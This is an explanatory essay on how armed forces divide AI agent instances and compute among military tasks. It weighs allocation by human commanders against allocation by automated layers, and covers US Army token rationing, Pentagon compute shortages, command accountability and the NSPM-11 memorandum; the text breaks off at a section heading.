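# Who would divide AI forces among tasks in a war, and whether simulated battles could guide the choice

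## What it means to allocate AI forces

Armed forces have begun to run AI systems in large numbers, and each force must divide those systems among competing jobs. For example, a headquarters that can run a thousand copies of an AI model at once could assign some to look for a way into the enemy's networks, some to watch its own networks for intruders, some to draft plans for the coming days, and some to simulate those plans and estimate how each would end. Allocation means deciding how many copies each job gets. People disagree about whether to leave that decision to a human commander, an AI system, or an AI system working within limits that a commander has set.

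### One pool of computing

Each running copy of a model is an AI instance. On its own, an instance reads and writes text. It becomes an AI agent once engineers give it tools (such as a program to run or a database to search), a memory and a goal, so that it can carry out a task in several steps. Cody Nichols, an officer who has led US cyber missions, uses much the same definition in an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, which argues that the Pentagon should place agents under commanders as it places troops.

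Compute, the processing capacity on which instances run, limits how many can work at once. Operators often measure its use in tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. The number of instances is only a rough measure of effort, because an agent that spends the night analysing hostile software may use many times more tokens than one that summarises reports. The compute needed also depends on the size of the model. Nichols runs dozens of agents at home, as a hobby, on six graphics cards and a stack of small desktop computers, using a model far smaller than those that need a data centre.

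A battalion takes months to train and days to move, and nobody can copy it. An operator with a trained model can start another instance as soon as a machine is free, and can switch an instance from planning to network defence in seconds by changing its instructions and tools. But all the AI tasks draw on the same compute, whereas a navy that sends out one more submarine takes nothing from the infantry that night. Running more attack agents leaves less compute for other tasks unless the headquarters finds more machines. The headquarters may also lose access to machines or models. Nichols, who wants units to control their own models, points out that an enemy can cut the link to a distant data centre, and that a dispute with a vendor can remove a model before any fighting starts.

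Instances can be reassigned quickly, but they are not equally good at every job. Nichols cites raw results from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. In those results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. If a headquarters moves 200 instances from simulation to network defence, they will be only as good at defence as the model is, and because they are copies, they are likely to share its blind spots.

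### Goals, numbers and permissions

The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines allocation as the distribution of limited forces and resources "among competing requirements". People discussing the allocation of AI forces tend to conflate three decisions. The first is which goals take priority, such as whether keeping the supply network running currently matters more than blinding the enemy's radar. The second is how many instances, or how much compute, each job gets. The third is what a given agent may do once it has a job. For example, an agent might be allowed to explore a hostile network but not to shut it down.

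Air forces have long decided how much effort to give each category of operation separately from choosing targets. They call this air apportionment, which the dictionary defines as assigning the total expected effort, by percentage or by priority, to the various air operations over a given period. Stockton, a US Air Force major, calls it the commander's tool for weighting main and supporting efforts in his monograph *Some Effects of Weapons Technology on Air Apportionment*.

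Allocating forces by number without specifying goals causes problems. US Marine aviation divides its effort among six functions, such as offensive air support, which includes strikes near friendly troops. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Aviation Apportionment*, that framework specifies how the aircraft will fly but not why, so a commander who wants to put more effort into one objective has to guess which function will serve it. An order that assigns 40 per cent of AI instances to network defence has the same gap, because it omits which network to defend and for what purpose.

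Permissions can change even when the number of agents on each task does not. The dictionary defines an alert order as a directive that starts detailed planning after a higher authority has approved a course of action (one candidate plan), but does not authorise anyone to carry the plan out. Similarly, a headquarters could set 900 of its thousand instances to planning a cyber attack and give none of them permission to launch it. If it gave that permission to a single agent, that agent might matter more than the other 999.

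Most public argument about human control is about permissions. A system with a human in the loop needs a person to approve each action, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can stop it. According to the former Pentagon official Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the US does not require a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, though officials and commentators often say it does. The Department of Defense asks for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes "operator-supervised"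 weapons, which a human can override and which are the nearest official match to a human on the loop.

The wording may soon change, since a national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse the directive's categories with one another and with the newer phrase "agentic warfare". A rule that a human must approve every cyber attack doesn't determine whether 50 or 500 agents prepare the attacks, or how many stay behind to defend, so humans could approve every action without deciding any of these numbers.

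### Three ways to divide the thousand

In the most familiar arrangement, a commander decides how many AI instances work on each task. Staff officers propose a split, perhaps with the help of software, and the commander approves it. The split stands until the commander changes it, so if intruders break into the supply network overnight, instances assigned to planning keep planning until someone with authority gives a new order.

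The commander could instead state the force's goal and let an allocation layer, an AI system that assigns other instances to tasks and moves them between tasks, decide how many instances each task gets. If an intrusion begins at three in the morning, the layer shifts instances to defence without waiting for approval, then shifts them back when the intrusion is over. A human may watch and hold a veto, which puts that person on the loop for allocation, or may only read the record the next day.

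In an arrangement between these, the commander sets goals and limits, and the layer moves instances within them. A limit might be a floor (never fewer than 300 instances on defence) or a ceiling (never more than 200 on attack). It might also restrict permissions, so that an instance moved to attack can prepare an operation but has no authority to launch one. This arrangement becomes allocation by AI if the limits are loose enough, and the layer has nothing to move if they are too tight. If a commander approves within seconds whatever split the software proposes, the software may in effect be setting the numbers.

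Armies already have a way to direct subordinates they cannot reach, called commander's intent. The dictionary defines it as a concise statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that helps subordinates act "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned". It is part of mission command, in which commanders plan centrally and leave execution to subordinates. A senior officer quoted in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Mission Command* calls it a myth that mission command means less control, and describes a shared understanding of intent as a powerful method of control.

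Nichols is convinced that agents can receive intent because he eventually learned to give it to his own, after failing at first and refining it. This is one person's experience with a home computing rig whose mission is to buy underpriced hardware, so it is weak evidence about war. A trained officer can fill in a two-sentence intent from years of shared education and habit, but an allocation layer choosing between 300 defenders and 500 needs some way to estimate which split serves the intent better.

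### How simulation enters the decision

A simulation layer, an AI-run system that plays out possible plans and reports their likely outcomes, can supply that estimate. It runs each candidate split many times against assumed enemy moves, scores the results and ranks the splits. A commander can read the ranking before approving a split, or an allocation layer can act on it directly.

Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, describe something close to this for military plans in general. Agents would run each plan through thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to expose weak assumptions and "validate" the plan, so that a commander could base the choice on probability-weighted analysis. The piece appeared on the blog of Scale AI, which is developing the system, and describes what its agents "will be designed" to do. Modelers use "validation" to mean checking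 a model's results against what happened in the real world. Running the same model more times may expose a weak plan, but it cannot show that the model is right.

Somebody has to choose which splits to test, how the simulated enemy behaves, what counts as success, and how much a lost network matters relative to a disabled radar. If the model gives cyber attacks large effects and treats a breach of the headquarters' own network as a short delay, the top-ranked split will assign many instances to attack. A commander who approves that split has complied with every rule about human approval, but the engineer who chose the length of the delay may have influenced the allocation more than the commander did. This is true under all three arrangements. Floors and ceilings limit the damage from a bad assumption, but if the commander uses the same simulation to set them, the assumption will affect them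 too.

Formally, a simulation's output is only advice. Even joint doctrine, the agreed manual of how US forces fight together, has the status of official advice, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, and the commander's judgment is "paramount in all situations". The Pentagon has described its new AI systems in similar terms. Its Agent Network, unveiled in June 2026, is meant to recommend courses of action while humans keep supervisory roles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, favour smaller staffs built around AI but still want human experts to verify what the systems recommend. The Pentagon's AI office supported their work, and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI. Whatever its formal status, a ranking's influence on the person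 who reads it depends on how far that person trusts it and what other information is available.

Simulations also use some of the compute they help to divide. More runs may improve the estimate, but each one takes compute from attack, defence and planning. Someone has to decide how much compute simulation gets, and running more simulations to find the right amount would use compute too.

### War games and combat simulations

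A combat simulation is a computer model that calculates the course of fighting from forces, weapons and rules. Analysts can run it thousands of times, changing one input each time. In a war game, players make the decisions of the opposing sides and then deal with the results. Between moves, somebody has to rule on what happened, which war gamers call adjudication. The ruling may come from an expert umpire, discussion among the players, fixed rules or a computer model. The use of computer models for adjudication is one reason people confuse war games with simulations. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) says that a simulation may be the "engine" that determines a war game's outcomes, but is not the war game itself.

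Official definitions have not always separated war games from simulations. The ministry's handbook quotes a NATO definition under which a war game is a simulation of a military operation by whatever means, but sets it aside because it leaves out the players' decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, which states that it is not an official NATO publication, goes further and requires the players to be human. If an automated system makes the decisions, the handbook classes the exercise as computer- or simulation-assisted analysis. *Wargaming and Combat Modeling for Analysis* (2019) adopts a definition by the war-gaming specialist Peter Perla that also depends on human players. The book traces the split to the Prussian Kriegsspiel. It likens war games to the "free" form, in which umpires relied on their judgment, and closed-loop simulations, which run without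 human decisions, to the "rigid" form, in which set rules decided the results.

War games and combat simulations produce different kinds of results. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month war game of a conflict between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The UK Ministry of Defence credits the game with a rework of British mobilisation plans, though the ministry wrote its handbook to revive war gaming and so had reason to choose a successful example. The game gave the army a problem to investigate, but no probability of a German victory. The NATO handbook cautions against using war games alone to estimate probabilities, because no two games are alike and they show possible outcomes rather than likely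 ones. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, takes the same view. A combat simulation can produce repeatable probabilities, but they may still be wrong.

An AI-run simulation layer does not count as war gaming by the NATO handbook's standard. Researchers who use language models as players still commonly call the result a war game, and in that wider sense the term covers any exercise in which people or AI systems make the opposing sides' decisions. A simulation layer can combine war gaming in this sense with combat simulation, so that AI agents choose each side's moves and the simulation calculates what follows. Its forecast can then be wrong because the agents make choices that no real enemy would make, or because the simulation miscalculates the fighting. The ranking that reaches the commander may not show which error occurred.

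## How armed forces share out AI capacity today

In June 2026 the US Army had to ration AI because its staff were using so much of it for administrative work. They use language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama through Ask Sage, a commercial platform, for personnel files, purchasing and other administration. In May the Army's Chief Information Officer (CIO), whose office buys tokens for the whole service, announced that staff could use as many as they liked. By mid-June they had used up the supply, and the CIO brought the limits back.

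### The Army's empty token pool

The story comes from an internal email that WIRED verified, and later accounts such as TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* rely on WIRED. The accounts disagree about whose tokens ran out. Suhy, in *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one*, writes that the email went to researchers and engineers at the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM), and he treats DEVCOM as the command that used up its allocation. But IBTimes UK's *US Army Reimposes AI Limits Weeks After Burning Through 'Unlimited' Token Pool* quotes the email as referring to "the Army CIO pool", which the whole service shared. It also quotes an employee who believed that the entire Army had used a year's worth of tokens. DEVCOM's engineers may well have been heavy users, since writing code takes far more tokens than writing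 letters, but neither account gives their share.

The CIO's office had designed the allowance to encourage use. Each user got at least 200,000 tokens a month and automatically received more after running out. People who rarely opened the service got reminders to use it. According to the US Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, when the service launched, the CIO had bought a limited number of tokens for the common pool, and organisations could buy more for themselves under an Army contract. So in principle, a unit with money to spare could keep using the service while a poorer one had to stop, whatever the two were working on.

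According to reports, the pool holds 100 million tokens for the year, which is so small that 500 users on the minimum allowance would use it up in a month. The figure may be monthly instead, because a listing on Amazon's AWS cloud marketplace offers an Ask Sage pack of 200 million tokens a month on a yearly contract costing $99,000. But that listing is for a different pack, so it doesn't confirm this.

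The email told staff that tokens were available again at current levels, but that nobody knew whether the CIO would refill the pool after 1 October. After WIRED published its story, an Army spokesperson confirmed that demand was high and said that the leadership manages the token pools centrally, according to the Russian-language report *Армия США объявила сотрудникам безлимитный доступ к ИИ, но вскоре вернула ограничения* (2026). The Army has not said how those leaders choose between tasks. By Suhy's account they didn't choose in June, when the same limits applied to someone tidying a slide deck and someone whose analysis would shape a decision about new equipment.

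The Army ran out of the Ask Sage usage it had paid for. The machines behind the service kept running, and a bigger contract would have ended the shortage. A force that runs out of machines has a harder problem, because data centres take time to build even when there is money for them.

### What 20 billion tokens a day amounts to

AI use was on a much larger scale during the war with Iran. Most accounts repeat a figure of 20 billion tokens a day, which comes from Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), an article on the 38-day US air campaign called Operation Epic Fury. A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that daily use had reached about 20 billion tokens "at one point". That number is a peak for the Maven Smart System, planning and targeting software built by the contractor Palantir. The article's subheading presented the peak as a daily rate, which Suhy and IBTimes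 UK then applied to all 38 days.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has given two lower figures. At a conference in May, he cited 894 million tokens a day in "agentic workflows" during the operation, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation*. In June, he told a court that Maven users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). He made the second statement to support a government motion to dismiss a lawsuit against a power plant that serves the AI company xAI, so he had a reason to stress how much the military depends on AI.

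These numbers are easier to compare when roughly converted into agents. If one agent handles 50 tokens a second without stopping, it uses 50 × 86,400, or 4.32 million, tokens a day.

| Reported use | Tokens a day | Agents running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, peak day of the Iran campaign (Breaking Defense) | about 20 billion | about 4,600 |
| Maven, top-secret network (C4ISRNET) | nearly 2 billion | about 460 |
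| Agentic workflows during the campaign (DefenseScoop) | 894 million | about 207 |
| Army pool, if 100 million tokens last a month | 3.3 million | fewer than one |

Doubling the assumed speed to 100 tokens a second would halve the peak to about 2,300 agents. The true number could be lower still, because many of the tokens went to people asking questions, with no agent involved. Usage totals also often include the text a model reads, and models read much faster than they write. On the other hand, few agents work around the clock, and at the original speed the same 20 billion tokens would supply almost 14,000 agents for eight hours each. Despite these uncertainties, a headquarters with a thousand instances to divide is within the range of what the US military already runs.

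Counting agents gives a very different impression of AI use from counting tokens. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that staff had deployed over 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. If all of them ran continuously at 50 tokens a second, they would use about 259 billion tokens a day. That is thirteen times Maven's peak, so most are presumably idle most of the time.

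None of these totals is broken down by task. The spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can search intelligence reports, draft summaries and suggest courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 20 billion was used for choosing targets and how much for planning, or whether anyone decided the proportions in advance.

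### Managing tokens like ammunition

Suhy, chief technology officer of Greystones Group, thinks the Pentagon was wrong to buy AI by subscription, as it buys software, because every query uses up part of a finite supply. He wants it to manage tokens the way it manages fuel, ammunition, airlift and satellite bandwidth. For each of those, he writes, somebody has the authority to raise one unit's share and cut another's.

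Ammunition rationing is an example of such a system. Under long-standing US Army practice, a unit's staff first estimates how many rounds each weapon will need per day for the planned operation, called the required supply rate. Higher headquarters check the estimates and add them up, and logistics staff compare the total with the available stocks and transport. If either is insufficient, the senior commander sets a lower figure, the controlled supply rate, which caps how much units may fire. The commander can set a higher rate for the main attack than for a supporting one. Subordinate commanders divide their share among their own units and can ask for more if the fighting departs from the plan.

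Commanders could allocate AI agents by the same steps. Suppose the network defenders ask for 300 agents, the planners for 500 and the simulation team for 600, but the headquarters has compute for only 1,000. The commander has to cut 400, and might give the defenders all 300 and split the remaining 700 between the other two. The hard part is the first step, estimating how many agents each task needs. Artillery staffs can draw on generations of experience with rates of fire, but a headquarters has very little experience of how many agents it takes to search a network for intruders.

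That may be why Suhy wants the Pentagon to measure use by person, task and model, in close to real time, before it writes any rules. He would then set limits by type of work, capping routine drafting but not critical analysis. Software would send each request to the cheapest model able to handle it. The Pentagon would keep a reserve closed to routine users and release it only under preset conditions. Its contracts now reward suppliers for volume. Under his plan, it would instead buy capped rights to use AI capacity, with access in order of priority.

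Most of this is sensible, though it has gaps. If critical analysis has no limit, every office has a reason to call its work critical, and someone must have the rank to refuse. Suhy has "an administrator" set the limits, which could mean a commander's operations officer or a technician in the CIO's office. The software that picks a model for each request would already do a modest amount of allocation itself, within limits set by people, since no one would review its individual choices.

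Computing capacity also differs from fuel because it can't be stored. An hour of computing that nobody uses is lost, so satellite bandwidth is a closer comparison. A reserve of purchased tokens is useful only to the extent that the supplier can run them all at once in a crisis, when every other customer in the Pentagon may be asking for the same thing. To keep a real reserve of compute, a headquarters must either leave machines idle or fill them with low-priority work that it can stop immediately.

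Suhy supports his case by comparing the Army's 100 million tokens a year with the wartime figure of 20 billion a day, a rate that would use up the Army's pool in about seven minutes. But the figures cover different services, and the first is an allowance while the second is a peak. As an executive, he may also have a commercial interest in the control software he recommends. His question about what happens to routine users when a crisis begins doesn't depend on either problem, and the equal limits in June suggest that the Army had no answer ready.

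### The shortage of computing power

Stanley told the May conference that his biggest fear was that the Pentagon might not keep up with its own users' demand, and "really not the adversary at this point." He called compute a bottleneck. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, is more pessimistic. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* quotes him as saying "we're never going to have" enough compute.

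One remedy is to use other people's machines. By May the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to bring their AI onto its classified networks, as DefenseScoop reported. A longer-term plan, which Stanley described to Congress, goes by the name AI Arsenal and has three tiers:

- National centres of 100 megawatts or more will train the largest models on classified data.
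- Regional centres of 10 megawatts or more will serve combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber, and will adapt models to local needs.
- Portable units of up to 1 megawatt will travel with forces in the field and keep working without a connection.

Stanley estimated that new infrastructure usually takes three to five years, so the Pentagon intends to rent commercial capacity while it builds on federal land. He was asking Congress for support at the time, and his statement gives no date by which any tier will be running.

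Stanley himself pointed out that rented capacity is vulnerable to attack. Early in the war, Iranian drones and missiles attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. After a successful strike, whoever divides the agents among tasks has to withdraw some of them within minutes.

More total compute also may not help the unit that is short of it. In the US Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, an Army official named Anderson says AI at the strategic level is "almost entirely unconstrained" by storage and compute, but that things are entirely different "down at the foxhole." Stanley is less optimistic about the strategic level, but both men expect scarcity near the front. A ship that has lost its link can use only the AI instances its own machines can run, even if many more are free in Virginia. Secrecy divides the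 supply further, because a machine cleared only for unclassified work can't take on a top-secret task. In practice, a commander has several small pools of compute and can move agents freely only within each one.

### Who has authority over the agents

The main programme for planning and targeting is the Agent Network, which the Pentagon unveiled in June. The January 2026 AI strategy set its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", according to Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026). The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Stanley runs, leads the work with the Pacific, Southern and European combatant commands. The CDAO also runs a simulation project, Ender's Foundry.

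The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) promises in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that agents will scan intelligence and put options before commanders "within seconds". The announcement leaves commanders with decisions about targets, but it doesn't cover how agents are divided between scanning for targets and other tasks. One of the two contractors it names, Lumbra, supplies "AI orchestration technology", a term that usually means software for coordinating several agents. Such software could divide agents among tasks, but the department hasn't said whether Lumbra's does, or who sets its priorities.

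In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a Pentagon intelligence security official with no direct part in Agent Network described offices rushing to build their own agents. The official considered it a major challenge to track how each agent performs, and the article concludes that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. If the official is right, a commander may not know how many agents are using the compute that he or she is supposed to divide.

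Army Cyber Command has tighter control, at least over the agents it builds itself. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, about ten people under a lieutenant colonel. The task force builds and trains agents and develops their harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, as Eubank explains in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. It trains each agent for a work role that a human would otherwise fill, such as developer, data engineer or host analyst. An agent must obtain a Job Qualification Readiness approval before it goes on a mission under human supervision, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*. If it makes a mistake, staff correct it and send it back for more training.

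Organising agents this way makes them easier to count and assign, because a commander who knows what a host analyst does has some idea of what ten host-analyst agents might do. DefenseScoop reported in August that the command had 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" searching the Pentagon's network every day. By October the task force had "mapped out" a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to the summary on DefenseScoop's *Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank* page, though the planned team may still be some way from working.

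Eubank's staff meet daily to decide which risks a human must answer for and which an agent could. So far humans answer for all of them. That rule concerns permissions, and his public remarks don't explain how he chooses between hunting for intruders and other work. The command avoids the large commercial models, partly because of what their tokens cost. Demand for defenders is also likely to rise, since the agents need protection too. After an exercise with technology companies in April, Eubank said the Army was at a "very nascent stage" of learning how to defend its own AI, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

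US Cyber Command, the combatant command for cyber operations, is responsible for attack as well as defence. It received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), which gives no amount. The command is spending it on trials of commercial AI and on infrastructure that lets operators switch between models. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, said that it is testing various degrees of human oversight but would never release a tool with no human involved. An earlier AI task force was part of the command's Cyber National Mission Force, whose commander could turn to it when she had "a hard problem", as General Haugh put it in GovCIO's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats*. This is the simplest form of allocation by a commander, and what she allocated was a team of human experts.

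The newest body, the Autonomous Warfare Command, is still a plan. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced it on 30 September 2026, with a four-star officer in charge and "service-like authorities", Military Times reported. Owen West, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, will lead an interim effort, Project Agincourt, to prepare for the command over the next year. Hegseth can't set it up alone, because the Senate must confirm a four-star commander and Congress controls the money. Congress granted comparable powers to Special Operations Command and Cyber Command by statute. Hegseth presented the new command as a way to field drones and other robots faster, and the reported plans don't put it in charge of AI agents that work on networks or write plans.

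### Who divides agents between cyber operations and planning

Planning agents come through the CDAO and the combatant commands, while cyber agents come through Army Cyber Command and Cyber Command. Both cyber commands have their own staff, and Cyber Command also has its own AI budget. Formally, the two routes meet only in the office of the defence secretary. No person or office that divides AI instances between cyber operations and planning is named in the Agent Network announcement, Stanley's testimony, or the published remarks of Eubank and Novotny.

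Probably nobody decides as a whole how an armed force's AI capacity is divided. Each organisation gets what its budget and contracts provide, and the overall split is the sum of those purchases. A general who wanted to move 200 agents from planning to network defence during an attack might find that they run on another organisation's machines, under that organisation's contract, and lack clearance for the network they would defend. Someone would have to put the compute under one authority before a commander or an allocation layer could divide the whole force.

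The evidence on other countries is much thinner. Stanley cites an estimate that the Chinese state has invested $150–300 billion in energy and compute for AI in recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal spending. He used it to argue for more American investment. The estimate covers national infrastructure and doesn't show what share the Chinese military can use or how it would divide that share. His testimony mentions allies mainly as partners in shared systems, such as the digital environment that the US, NATO and the European Union use to coordinate aid and training for Ukraine. Sharing data doesn't require them to share compute, and Stanley doesn't describe any rule for whose agents would run first if they did.

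## The case for human commanders setting the allocation

Official American policy suggests that a single commander who controlled a whole pool of AI instances would also decide how to divide it. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. Defenders of human command write mostly about weapons and seldom about dividing agents among tasks, but their reasons apply to both.

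### Choosing whose risk to accept

Suppose a headquarters has 700 agents to divide between cyber attack and network defence, and a simulation that never makes a mistake. With 500 agents on attack and 200 on defence, there is a 70 per cent chance of blinding the enemy's radar before an air raid, and a 30 per cent chance of losing the supply network for two days. With the numbers reversed, the chances fall to 45 and 10 per cent. Call the value of blinding the radar R and the cost of losing the supply network S. The attack-heavy split is better if

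0.70R − 0.30S > 0.45R − 0.10S, which simplifies to R > 0.8S.

So the commander should favour attack if blinding the radar is worth more than four-fifths as much as keeping the supply network. The four-fifths figure comes from the simulation, but further runs would not show whether blinding the radar is worth that much.

How to divide the AI forces depends partly on whose safety counts for more. Pilots flying the raid gain most from a blinded radar, while soldiers at the front run short of ammunition if the supply network fails, and neither group chooses the split. It also depends on what the war is for. A government about to open ceasefire talks may care more about keeping its army supplied than about another raid. On this view, people whom political leaders have appointed and can dismiss should rank these aims.

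The law of armed conflict requires similar judgments. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. These duties concern attacks and don't fix how many agents work on each task, but the allocation can affect whether a force meets them. If an allocation layer moves 40 of the 50 agents that check target lists for schools and hospitals to finding new targets, each target gets less checking. Somebody would then have to explain why it wasn't feasible to keep more than ten agents on the checks.

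These arguments show that people must supply the values, but a commander who could write down R and S in advance could let software calculate the allocation. A defender of human command can answer that commanders often don't know what they would give up until they face the choice, and that their priorities change during a war. That seems right, but it supports frequent human review more than it supports having a human choose every number in the allocation.

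### Moving agents into attack

Moving agents into cyber attack can also widen a war. Agents have to explore enemy networks to prepare an attack, and a defender who notices them can't easily tell whether they are there to spy or to do damage. If an allocation layer raised their number from 200 to 500 overnight because the larger number did better in a simulation, the enemy might take the surge for the start of a larger attack and strike first, even if every agent had stayed within its permissions. Political leaders who reserve the decision to escalate therefore have reason to control large shifts of agents as well as launch orders.

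Annett (2026), a research fellow at the US National Defense University, writes in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that having a human in the loop "allows legal clarity and escalation control" when a decision commits a force to a course. She supports this view only in part, because she would let authority move between people and machines as the pace of fighting and the risk of escalation change. Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned at a press briefing that opaque AI systems raise the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation, according to a UN News item that kolaking reposted as *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*.

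Both warnings concern military AI in general, and neither describes a case in which reassigning agents started or widened a fight. The argument also applies only to moves into attack, so it doesn't support requiring a general's approval before moving idle planning agents to network defence.

### Someone has to answer for the result

During the war with Iran, a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. NDTV doesn't attribute the strike to AI, but any such investigation depends on finding the people who made the decisions, asking what they knew, and disciplining them if they were at fault. Investigators could read an allocation layer's log of what it did, but the military couldn't discipline it for a bad decision.

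Former officials Nguyen and Horowitz put accountability at the centre of military AI policy in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Horowitz thinks policy should ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable, and says experts from both parties have argued this for years. He has some stake in the matter, since he ran the Pentagon office responsible for revising the directive on autonomous weapons, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted at the time.

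Under the doctrine of command responsibility, criminal law already makes commanders answer for what others do. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or had reason to know about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the court.

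The doctrine of command responsibility assumes that a subordinate committed a crime, and software can't form criminal intent. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. The formation scatters before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts single tanks and breaks the law, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. An allocation layer would make responsibility even harder to trace, because it would decide only how many agents look for tanks. If a commander chose the split, an inquiry could at least examine that decision.

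### What Memorandum 11 requires

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, mainly to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Horowitz describes it as making commanders responsible for ensuring that AI is used appropriately, but the wording is narrower. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for ensuring that their organisations meet "these obligations". The obligations listed just before are bans on using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and a duty to respect civil liberties and privacy. A law firm also reads the passage as being about Americans' privacy and civil liberties, in an alert on LexBlog, *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and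 streamline procurement* (2026). So a commander would not breach it by dividing agents badly and losing a battle.

Horowitz's broader reading has some support elsewhere. The memorandum opens by praising an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" running from the democratic process to the people who carry out the mission. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists clear lines of accountability among its aims. Such statements of purpose can help officials interpret unclear instructions, but they don't require any particular action.

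The definition of the chain of command, which bears more directly on allocation, is the "properly designated succession of individuals through which authority, direction, and control is exercised". "Individuals" almost certainly means people, so an allocation layer can't be part of the chain. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court read the same word in patent law that way and ruled that an AI system cannot be an inventor.

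That doesn't stop a commander from using one. Suppose a colonel sets goals and a layer divides a thousand agents to serve them. The chain of individuals ends with the colonel, and the layer counts as her equipment, like a radio. But suppose the layer also directs her human subordinates. At three in the morning it takes 200 agents from a captain who is planning a river crossing, and tells him to postpone the work. The captain has received direction from something that is not an individual. The colonel could fix this with a standing order that the layer's reassignments carry her authority. The chain would again consist of people, although she might be asleep when the layer reassigned the agents.

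A stricter reading would require a person to approve every reassignment. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, which requires AI to be controllable and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person in that role is on the loop, supervising the system without having to approve each decision. The memorandum most likely requires an accountable human above the layer and leaves open how much the layer decides.

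The memorandum protects commanders' authority most firmly against companies. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The memorandum now tells agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that forces depend on. This secures commanders' access to AI agents but doesn't settle how much of the allocation they may leave to software.

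The memorandum also creates no enforceable rights, so outsiders cannot sue to enforce it. Horowitz himself doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out a policy built on accountability.

### Whether the autonomous weapons directive applies

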